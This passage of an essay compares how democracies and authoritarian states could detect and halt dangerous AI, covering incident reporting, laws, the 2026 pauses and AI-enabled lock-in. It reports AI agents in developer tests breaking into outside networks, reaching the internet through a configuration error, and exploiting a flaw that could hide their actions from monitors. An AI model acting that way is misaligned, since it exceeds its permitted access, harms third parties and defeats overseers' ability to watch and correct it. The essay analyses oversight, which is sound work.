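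The study can't show whether a ruler knows the true figure and lies to the public or local officials lie to the ruler. Only the second would keep him from stopping a dangerous AI. Both have happened. Stalin's government executed the officials in charge of the 1937 census because it disliked the results, which gave their successors good reason to report what it wanted. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that GDP figures were unreliable and that he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. A ruler who distrusts his officials can find substitutes like these for economic figures, but it is hard to think of one for reports on what an AI system is doing inside a developer's computers. He would need inspectors who could understand the system and weren't afraid of him.

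### Why the Party might stop sooner

One can also argue that an authoritarian government would be better at stopping. In Patel's interview *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, points to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier then responsible for AI. Shih paraphrases Ding as saying that China should invest in AI but not go all out before it knows where the brakes are.

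Shih takes the remark seriously because the Party's leaders are very afraid that somebody, abroad or among their own colleagues, will use AI to take power from them. He expects the Party to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down, since every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

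An AI that escapes human control is a rival to whoever holds power, so this argument requires only that the Party care about itself, not about humanity. Shih says its leaders will accept slower growth, and even deaths, rather than lose some of their power. An American president who halted a leading developer would face angry investors and perhaps a lawsuit, whereas China's leaders have stopped profitable businesses with little warning. In July 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. They halted Ant Group's share sale ten days after Jack Ma's speech.

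The Party is also enthusiastic about AI. Patel reminded Shih that after DeepSeek's success, big Chinese companies rushed to adopt its model, and Xi Jinping met Liang Wenfeng and other industry heads and urged them to speed up. Shih agreed that the government wants to develop AI and would invest heavily in it, and said that beating the United States matters a great deal to Xi personally. If one adviser told Xi that a system was dangerous and another told him that the Americans were six months from a decisive lead, his fear of rivals would give him reasons both to stop and to continue.

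DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why so many people assume that China would rush ahead if Western companies slowed down. One reply was that China may see itself as the older and wiser power, trying to restrain a reckless America. Another commenter, who had spent almost a decade in China, thought the country was no more worried about such dangers than anyone else. He argued that China loses nothing by calling for restraint while it is behind. The same doubt applies to Ding's speech. Placing people with real authority to stop work inside leading companies would be better evidence, but Shih's account of the team at DeepSeek is inferred from what other internet companies have.

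### What China's brakes are for

When Patel asked what would make the team at DeepSeek shut down an AI, Shih's first example was an AI producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could control it. A team watching for banned material would have no reason to stop a model that pursued its own aims but avoided banned subjects. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so it cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

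China's registration rules, in force since August 2023, have a similar gap. They cover only services for the public, so developers don't have to register a model they are still training or using only internally. Registration gives officials regular contact with developers and lets them stop a service from opening to the public, which is more than American officials can usually do. But officials see the system late and mainly check the content it produces. An agent that escaped during testing could do damage before its developer had to register it.

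Reporting rules in force in China since November 2025 are stricter. Most network operators have four hours to tell the authorities about a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. It is unclear how these rules would apply to a developer whose AI agent had broken into somebody else's network. Whether people obey the rules also depends on how those who report bad news are treated.

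China's handling of COVID is a discouraging precedent. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system that let hospitals report dangerous infections directly to Beijing, so that local officials couldn't hide them. In December 2019 doctors in Wuhan saw a strange pneumonia, but local health officials controlled what the hospitals reported. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat, and on 3 January the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false rumours. He died of the disease in February, before the government withdrew the reprimand. On 23 January the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, at a few hours' notice, which few democracies could have done.

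Warning the leader privately isn't safe either. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao Zedong a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the campaign to industrialise the countryside. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed him and intensified the campaign, and tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine. Today's Party has far more scientific expertise than Mao's did, and Shih says experts often brief its leaders and have to answer unscripted questions. But he also says Xi has moved decisions out of the Politburo Standing Committee, whose members were formally equals and sometimes overruled the leader, into small groups where nearly everyone ranks below him. Nobody in those groups will argue with him, and officials who are slow to carry out his decisions risk being purged.

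So in China the third step depends largely on Xi. If an expert convinces him, work could stop that day across the whole industry. If not, no colleague, court or newspaper is likely to take the matter up again. An American engineer whom the chief executive ignores can still appeal to the board, a regulator, Congress and the press.

Chinese scientists do discuss the danger. In the replies to DMMF, someone who had taught in a Chinese university thought people there had plenty of freedom to talk about AI risks, because only a few subjects are censored, mainly the Party, Xi and a few regions. That fits the amount of Chinese safety research. But writing a general paper about loss of control is much safer than reporting that a project the leadership wants finished has gone wrong.

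### Eighty-four days in Australia

In 2026, American developers had many chances to show how well an open system handles warnings. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent bypassed the blocks on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

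Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the website | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | Nearly eight weeks |
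| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | Four weeks |
| Agency confirms the weakness and closes the website | 15 September | Five days |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | Four days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach. The longest delay was in noticing the breach, which OpenAI found only when it searched billions of past runs. Nobody in Australia noticed it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. If OpenAI staff had spotted the breach the day it happened, they would have had a clear warning, weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, that agents in internal tests were breaking into other people's systems.

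OpenAI's four-week wait before sending its email is harder to excuse. The company told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Kwon admits in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that OpenAI should have passed on partial information much sooner. OpenAI also sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting such incidents that gave six examples but omitted this one. As Tom's Hardware explains, the framework puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track".

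The Australian government was also slow and secretive. Services Australia first rated the incident low-impact, and its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. His concern about publicity is understandable while a website is still vulnerable, but a democratic government might use the same concern to hide an embarrassing incident.

The democratic system did well at exposing all this. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach within days of his office hearing of it. Members of parliament questioned OpenAI in public, and a request by a senator from an opposing party led to the release of the documents in November. Because Australia published those documents, we can date the delays to the minute. Nobody can draw up such a table for a Chinese developer, so a shorter list of known Chinese incidents would be weak evidence that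 fewer occurred.

Australia is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. But a legal duty may not make reporting prompt. Australian organisations must already report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, and a federal audit found that Services Australia filed 117 of its 165 reports at least 50 days after it learned of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The new law would need short deadlines and a regulator willing to penalise late reports, even from another part of the government.

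### What the law now requires

In the United States, most of the law on these dangers comes from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees responsible for safety when they report a serious danger, and requires developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act, which built on the California law, and a 2026 Illinois law, the first in the country to require outside safety auditors.

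Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law, SB 53, did not apply to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, says failing to cover the attack was a mistake. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by Wiener, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

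The European Union has stronger legal powers. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are so new that there is little record of their use.

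| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | "Without undue delay" | One to four hours, under general cybersecurity rules |
| Power over a dangerous model | Fines | Fines, restriction or withdrawal from the market | Refusing or suspending a public service, plus informal orders |
| Models still in training or internal testing | Few duties | Few duties before release | No registration until the public can use them |

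The last row is the most worrying for loss of control. Lawmakers in all three places wrote their rules mainly for products, but OpenAI's agents caused their damage during internal tests. An AI that can escape its developer may do so before it becomes a product.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has now asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that it wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past other organisations' security. The proposal addresses the step that failed in June, though OpenAI's change of position could be seen as an attempt to place on competitors a burden it already carries.

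Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November the state recommended ongoing oversight of developers and ways for California to respond to emergencies. Legislators would still have to pass these proposals. Ziosi (2026) expects in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 will influence AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

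Whistleblower protection helps only with the second step. The OpenAI staff who saw suspicious activity before the attack on Hugging Face advised that stopping it wasn't required because they misjudged the danger, not because a law silenced them. The nuclear regulator's managers had also misjudged the danger in 1979. The outside auditors whom Illinois requires could help more with judging danger, because they don't depend on the developer for promotion and may be quicker to believe that one of its projects has gone wrong. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the outside evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors.

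On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, and none of its promises gives the government power to stop a training run.

### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

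Developers stopped important work several times in 2026, but only one of the main stops was a legal order.

| Start | What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | The Commerce Department | Nearly three weeks |
| August | Some of OpenAI's frontier training | OpenAI | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run |
| By late August | Some of Anthropic's riskier training and outside hacking tests | Anthropic | Several weeks |
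| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days |

The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The Commerce Department cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that Anthropic called the move disproportionate.

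Anthropic's executives went to Washington to argue their case. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls after his department reviewed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Fable 5 returned to general use, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

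This episode weakens the view that democracies can't stop AI quickly. The American government acted as fast as China's might have, because it had a suitable law and the company obeyed. But the government was worried about what people might do with the models, not about losing control of them, and it didn't order Anthropic to stop training. The public also couldn't judge whether the danger was real. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's restrictions at the time, so some people were bound to suspect that the order was a punishment. If a government can halt a company without giving reasons, it will sometimes halt the wrong one, and people will be less likely to believe the next warning after each doubtful order.

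The companies decided on all the training pauses themselves. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, said in a post on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier work for several weeks.

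OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This was a serious response that delayed work on its most valuable models and made them safer to train.

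OpenAI also decided when the pause should end. It announced on 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had not verified that OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. If the company had restarted too soon, the public would have found out too late to object.

No law required these pauses, but OpenAI was under a lot of outside pressure. The attack on Hugging Face was public, and journalists and legislators in several countries were asking questions. A developer that expects the press to report its failures has a stronger reason to stop early, so political freedom probably contributed to the pauses even though no official ordered them. But publicity works only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it wouldn't help with a model that hid its behaviour well.

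Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. On 4 September they asked the leading developers to negotiate a common pace for their work and have independent experts verify it. Each company would give up less by pausing under such an agreement, since its American rivals would be pausing too. Legislators would still have to decide who could order a pause if the companies refused. At present an engineer in California who sees a model escape during training can report it without fear of losing her job, but the executives who want the model finished usually decide whether the training stops.

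## What foreigners and later generations can expect

If the new system does what its builder wants and gives the builder a decisive lead, the builder's choices will affect billions of people who have no vote in the builder's country, and everyone born after them.

American law protects foreigners much less than it protects Americans. In 2020 the Supreme Court repeated that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Intelligence agencies can collect the messages of a foreigner abroad without the individual warrant they would need for an American's. Proposals for limiting AI often make the same distinction. One of the two limits that Anthropic refused to give up covers only mass surveillance of Americans, and Amodei's proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons would apply only inside the United States.

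Foreigners' own governments can still protect them by bargaining, because even a superpower needs bases, customers and goods from abroad. But a builder with enough AI and robots wouldn't need much from anyone, so foreigners would depend largely on its goodwill.

A democracy's goodwill can do a lot for foreigners. In 2003 the United States started PEPFAR, a programme that pays for HIV treatment, mostly in Africa. The American government credits it with saving about 25 million lives. In January 2025 a new administration froze most foreign aid, and some clinics had to turn away patients, who had no vote in American elections.

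### Do democracies fight fewer wars?

Democracies rarely, if ever, go to war with each other, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. They have two main explanations. One is that leaders who are used to settling disputes by bargaining at home expect the same from another democracy. The other is that voters bear the burden of war, so leaders who need their votes hesitate to start one. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace*, a literature review from Stanford University, concludes that the best statistical work supports democracy as a main cause of the peace but hasn't established how democracy produces it.

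*Is Democracy a Cause of Peace?* describes near-universal agreement that pairs of democracies fight less, but fierce dispute about why. Some critics credit trade or shared national interests. *Triangulating War* (2018) points out that most studies look at two countries at a time and ignore everyone else. Britain and West Germany, for example, may have stayed at peace after 1949 because both feared the Soviet Union. When the analysis accounts for common enemies, the statistical support for the democratic peace disappears, and pairs of democracies even appear more prone to conflict than pairs of one democracy and one autocracy. The analysis counts threats and shows of force as well as wars, so democracies might still be unusually good at stopping a quarrel before it becomes a war.

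A decisive lead would weaken two of these explanations. Voters who oppose wars because of the deaths and expense would have less reason to oppose one that robots could fight and win in a week. If democracies stay friendly because they share enemies, a builder that no enemy could threaten would have less need of allies. The habit of bargaining might survive, but it depends on who is in office. In January 2025 Donald Trump wouldn't rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a democracy and a US ally, though a year later he said he wouldn't use force.

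The finding also covers only people who live in democracies. Nord and colleagues class both India and China as autocracies, and those two alone have about a third of the world's population. Reassuring their citizens would require evidence that democracies are more peaceful towards everyone, which is much weaker. Early statistical work found that democracies avoided fighting each other, but did not find that they fought less overall. Some later researchers find them somewhat more peaceful in general, but the question remains open.

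Counting wars also misses other ways one country can impose its will on another. The United States helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 without sending an army. AI that was good at persuasion, hacking and political strategy would make this kind of interference easier, and voters might never hear about it.

### When democracies kill civilians

If a democracy does go to war, one might expect its voters to object to killing civilians. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, examined wars between states from 1816 to 2003 to find out why governments target civilians. His statistical analysis supports two causes:

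- Desperation. In a long war of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, a government becomes anxious to win and to reduce its own losses. It attacks civilians in the hope of making the enemy give up.
- Conquest. A government that wants to annex territory kills or drives out the people living there, because they could help the enemy now or rebel later.

Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which Downes studied in detail, fits the first explanation. Britain had an elected parliament and a lively press but still tried to starve German civilians into surrender.

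A second study, *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007), counted civilian deaths in wars from 1900 to 2003. It found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, democracies killed about as many civilians as autocracies, and perhaps more. They also did not seem to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars.

Selectorate theory suggests a reason. An elected leader needs to keep the support of soldiers' families and avoid losing a war, but he needs nothing from enemy civilians, who have no part in choosing him or keeping him in power. If bombing a city would save his own troops, accountability to voters makes him more likely to bomb it.

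The claim that democracies are worse is less secure than the claim that they are no better. Few wars kill 50,000 civilians, so the result probably depends heavily on the two world wars, in which the democracies had the ships and bombers to kill on that scale. *Covenants Without the Sword* covers the same years and finds no evidence that regime type explains the targeting of civilians. It also finds no visible effect from signing the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, even among democracies. *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book on the subject in The Wilson Quarterly, argues that regime type mattered more in the world wars than Downes allows. The Holocaust supports that objection, since Germany murdered about six million Jews, most of them from countries it had occupied, and no democracy did anything comparable in those wars.

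A first builder with a decisive lead would have little reason to be desperate. It could win quickly and lose few soldiers, so it wouldn't need to starve or bomb anyone into surrender. That would make foreigners safer whichever country was ahead. The danger from desperation is greater before anyone has such a lead, if two powers with similar AI fight a long war. The second cause, the desire for territory, would remain, because a builder that wanted land for its own settlers would still have a motive to remove the inhabitants. So whether the builder wants territory matters more to foreigners than whether it is a democracy.

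### Would American voters object?

In July 2015, Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth College tested American voters' restraint by giving a representative sample of Americans an invented news story that reproduced the choice Truman faced in 1945. As Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the story, the United States imposes sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops to march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

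Different groups read different versions of the story. Sagan and Valentino's *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports the first two results, and Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* reports the result for the version with a peace offer.

| Alternative to the ground invasion | Response |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 56% preferred it |
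| Conventional air strike that kills 100,000 civilians | 67% preferred it |
| Nuclear strike that kills 2 million civilians | About 60% would approve |
| Nuclear strike that kills 100,000, with a peace deal also on offer | 40% favoured the strike |

People may approve of a strike that they wouldn't have ordered themselves, but approval barely changed when the death toll rose twentyfold. Sagan told a Harvard audience that the difference between the two figures was statistically insignificant but politically very significant, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Two in five respondents still chose to kill 100,000 people in the version that offered a peace deal, under which Iran's supreme leader would have stayed on as a figurehead without power, much as Japan's emperor did.

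Most supporters of the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for the attack on the warship because they hadn't overthrown their government. If American voters generally think this way, people who live under dictators can expect less mercy from them than other foreigners can, despite having no safe way to remove their governments.

Other researchers think the survey makes Americans look too ruthless. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated one of its main questions with some changes and concluded that in a real case a majority would probably oppose such an attack. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, 80 percent of their respondents knew that targeting civilians is a war crime. Of those, 45 percent chose to strike the city, compared with 72 percent of those who didn't know. UMass Amherst reports that respondents were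 also much less willing to strike if the researchers first asked them to think about law and ethics. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen examined whether such surveys might change what people think the law allows.

But those two percentages imply that about half of all respondents still chose the strike (0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 72 ≈ 50). The replication's new finding is that voters are easier to restrain when somebody reminds them of the law. In a democracy, journalists and opposition politicians can remind them during a war if they know what the government is planning. A Chinese critic of a Chinese war would be taking a much greater risk. There is no equivalent result here for Chinese citizens, so the survey can't show which public is more ruthless. It shows only that an American president who wanted to kill many foreigners might well have public support.

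### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest precedent for a decisive lead is the period from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, then never used them again. In June 1946 it offered to hand its bombs to an international authority once an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the talks failed. Some Westerners, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control.

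Truman didn't do that, even when seriously provoked. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off road and rail access to West Berlin. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but they couldn't carry atomic bombs. He supplied the city by air until the blockade ended eleven months later.

The American atomic monopoly is probably the best example of a democracy holding back from world domination, but it fell well short of a decisive lead. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet army in Europe was far larger than the American one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people without making the Soviet Union surrender. Truman may have held back because he was decent, because American voters wanted the troops home, or because he expected a long and terrible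 war. Of these reasons, only decency would restrain a president whose AI could disarm every rival without troops or bloodshed.

The American nuclear monopoly is also the only case we have. Stalin never had a monopoly, so we can only guess what he would have done with one. A different American president might have chosen differently, especially since nuclear command rests with one person.

Even during those four years, some foreigners had reason to complain. In March 1946 the US Navy moved all 167 inhabitants of Bikini, a Pacific atoll that America had captured from Japan, to test atomic bombs there. It resettled them on another atoll with too little food, where they came close to starving. Their descendants still can't live safely on Bikini. The islanders were no threat to the United States and had nothing it needed except their land.

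### Authoritarian or merely aggressive?

Some critics of Amodei argue that foreigners should worry about whether a country attacks others, not whether it is authoritarian, because a government imposes authoritarian rule on its own people. Amodei partly concedes this last point when he writes that Chinese citizens are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP. The recent record of attacking other countries doesn't favour the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 and fought Iran in 2026. China's last full-scale war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. The critics add that treating China as an enemy could make it one, because each side's defensive preparations look aggressive to the other.

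The distinction is sound, and the weak evidence that democracies are more peaceful in general supports it. But China's record partly reflects what it could get away with. It took control of Tibet by force in 1950–51, claims most of the South China Sea, and says it may use force to take Taiwan. American military power has given it good reasons not to try. Nobody knows how either China or the United States would behave if no other country could deter it.

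Amodei worries about that change. He asks whether a dictator who controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could use it to dominate the whole world and upset the existing balance of power. In that case, we could infer little from the fact that the dictator had not tried to expand before, because he had never been able to. The same reasoning applies to a democracy, so it doesn't show that an autocracy would be more likely to expand.

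A dominant power's system of government matters to the foreigners it rules. An autocracy that extended its rule would probably govern its new subjects at least as harshly as its old ones, while a democracy might grant them rights. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, and helped set up elected governments in both that later disagreed with it freely. The Soviet Union set up communist governments in eastern Europe and sent tanks against the Hungarians in 1956 and the Czechoslovaks in 1968.

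Japan and West Germany were favourable cases, because America wanted them as allies against the Soviet Union. Democracies have also ruled foreigners for long periods without giving them a real say. In 1943, a famine killed perhaps three million people in Bengal, then under British rule. Bengalis had no vote for the British parliament, and the war cabinet in London repeatedly refused requests for more grain shipments. A democratic builder still seems likely to rule foreigners better than an authoritarian one would, but they would be much safer with enough power of their own to refuse its demands. A multilateral project would give some of them a share of control.

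### How a regime could last

Later generations are in a weaker position than foreigners today, because they can't bargain, protest or fight. Historically, they have relied on being able to undo what their ancestors did, which lock-in would prevent.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of people's values perfectly into the far future. They argue that people could also build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

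It is easiest to see how this might work with stored text. Suppose a regime keeps its founding rules on eleven machines, and each machine has a 1 percent chance each year of corrupting a particular line. Once a year the machines compare their copies and restore whatever the majority have. The line can be lost only if at least six copies fail in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about

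462 × 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰,

where 462 is the number of ways to choose six machines out of eleven. Over a million years this adds up to roughly 0.04 percent. The figures are invented, and one fire or sabotage could destroy several machines together, but more copies in more places would reduce that risk too.

People can come to read a text differently even when its wording stays the same. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, and judges now use those words to forbid punishments its drafters accepted. A regime could use AI to prevent this kind of change by storing the system that interprets its rules along with the rules. Whenever a dispute arose, it could restart the original system from a backup and consult it. This assumes that developers have learned to build AI whose aims they understand and that stays faithful to them. If they haven't,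 the regime might preserve the AI's values instead of its own.

A regime also has to stay in power. Authoritarian regimes have usually changed for reasons that AI could remove:

Jones and Olken found that autocrats' deaths often altered their countries' growth, for better or worse. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners within months. Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, tried to prevent such a change, and in 1977 his government promised to uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all his instructions. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping had outmanoeuvred Hua, and China began its market reforms. If AI systems built to follow Mao's instructions had run the army and the ministries, Deng would have had no officers or officials to win over.

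A dictator who names a strong heir creates a rival, but if he names nobody, his colleagues fight over the succession. Either way, factions may offer concessions to win support. However, a ruler with automated security forces could program them to obey whichever successor his rules selected, leaving the losing factions without troops.

**The people revolt.** On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces didn't fire on them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Automated forces would shoot if ordered to, and good surveillance might stop most marches from starting.

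Foreign defeat has ended many dictatorships, but a regime with a decisive lead has no foreign army to fear. It might still reform if its ruler changed his mind. If AI medicine kept him alive for centuries, he would have time to do so, but also time to become a worse ruler.

A democratic government could also lock in its preferences. A party that expects to lose the next election has a motive to build its views into the AI systems that run the state before it leaves. It would face resistance that a dictator wouldn't, from courts, opponents who expect to govern soon, and perhaps its own members. Elections also get people used to the idea that the next government may reverse what this one has done. Both are reasons to expect lock-in to come more slowly under a democratic builder, giving people more time to prevent it.

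### A comfortable future that misses most of its value

The Effective Altruism Forum essay on a CCP-led future argues that the average person in it might be quite well off, but that such a future would be worse in other ways.

Its case for decent average welfare addresses three common fears. The first is repression. Governments police speech because they fear losing power, so a regime that nobody could overthrow might not mind complaints. Tiny drones could stop actual violence, so it would have less need to punish people for their opinions. The second fear is that central planning will fail. It has failed in the past partly because planners couldn't process enough information, but a superintelligence might at least avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward. The third fear is the persecution of minorities. They might be a tiny share of a population of trillions spread through space, either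 because the regime had absorbed them by force or because it had left them out of its settlements.

The argument about minorities depends on adding up welfare across everyone who will ever live. By that count, the destruction of Uyghur or Tibetan culture barely affects the total if enough other people are happy. Readers will reject this step if they think a government can't make up for persecuting one people by creating many contented members of another. The essay itself admits that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything.

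The essay then argues that the best possible future would probably be very different from anything people now want. Over the last few centuries, many societies have come to take seriously the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and similar changes may lie ahead. The most important could concern digital minds (conscious beings that exist in computers), if these are possible. If a future civilisation contained trillions of them and treated them as property, human comfort would matter little by comparison. To discover mistakes on that scale, a society needs people who can defend strange views and win others over, and one-party rule makes this harder. On this account, a CCP-led future would be pleasant for most of its inhabitants but would stop improving.

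The argument works only if the best future is enormously better than an ordinary good one and free debate greatly improves the odds of reaching it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary good future is worth 5 and the best future is worth 1,000. A pluralistic society has a 10 percent chance of reaching the best future and a one-party society has a 1 percent chance; otherwise each gets the ordinary one. The pluralistic society is then worth 104.5 on average and the one-party society about 15. If the best future is worth only 10, the averages are 5.5 and 5.05, which are almost the same.

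Taiwan provides some support for the link to free debate. According to the essay, it shares much of China's cultural heritage but has become more liberal and more open to new moral ideas since it built democratic institutions. For instance, Taiwan legalised same-sex marriage in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled for it. This contrast with China suggests that the obstacle is the Party, not Chinese culture.

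The claim that most moral progress began in the West is weaker. Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BC, banned the killing of many kinds of animals, and Jains and Buddhists had argued for sparing animals before him. American farms still keep billions of animals a year in cruel conditions. The CCP outlawed arranged marriage and concubinage in 1950. Autocrats can bring about moral reform, sometimes faster than democracies can. But they do so only when they happen to agree with it, and their subjects can't make them correct their mistakes.

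### Would Western pluralism survive?

Several of the essay's readers doubted that the West offers what the argument promises. One was torn and might even have slightly preferred a CCP-led future, despite their family's history with the Party, but considered both prospects extremely risky.

One of that reader's reasons was economic. People in a market economy have different aims, so they waste resources on cheating, bargaining and conflict. An economy run by copies of one AI, or by systems that share its values, would avoid much of this waste and could outcompete other economies. If so, competition would gradually remove the variety of values that moral progress is supposed to depend on, even in a country that kept its elections. The argument that superintelligence destroys democracy by concentrating power reaches much the same conclusion by a different route. The loss of variety isn't inevitable,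 because governments often accept some inefficiency for other aims, as when they break up monopolies. But a government in a hard race with a rival might feel unable to accept that inefficiency.

Pluralism could also survive in a harmful form. Groups with their own AI might withdraw into self-sufficient communities or space colonies and live by their own rules. Some of those rules could be dreadful, and without a common government nobody could protect the people or digital minds living under them. The same reader particularly feared people who believe that some beings deserve endless punishment, and thought such people were more common in the West.

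A survey that another participant had helped to run suggests otherwise. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed creating eternal extreme punishment for people who deserve it, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. But the researchers kept only 1,084 of 2,980 responses after removing careless ones, answers to such abstract questions are unreliable, and the gap between the countries is too small to support a conclusion. It is more alarming that at least a tenth of respondents in both countries gave that answer, because a small group with its own superintelligence might be able to act on it.

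Democracy's advantage for later generations is that people can reverse a bad decision, but they lose that advantage if the decision is made permanent. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they voted to allow it. If the 1959 result had been written into the rules of an AI that no later vote could change, Switzerland's century of democracy would not have helped women get the vote.

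## Whether a democratic lead is worth racing for

Someone could be certain that a democratic first builder would treat its own people, foreigners and later generations better than an authoritarian one would, and still not want it to race. Racing makes a democracy more likely to build transformative AI first, but it also leaves every builder less time to test its systems. If nobody can control the AI, it makes no difference whether a democracy built it.

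### When racing pays

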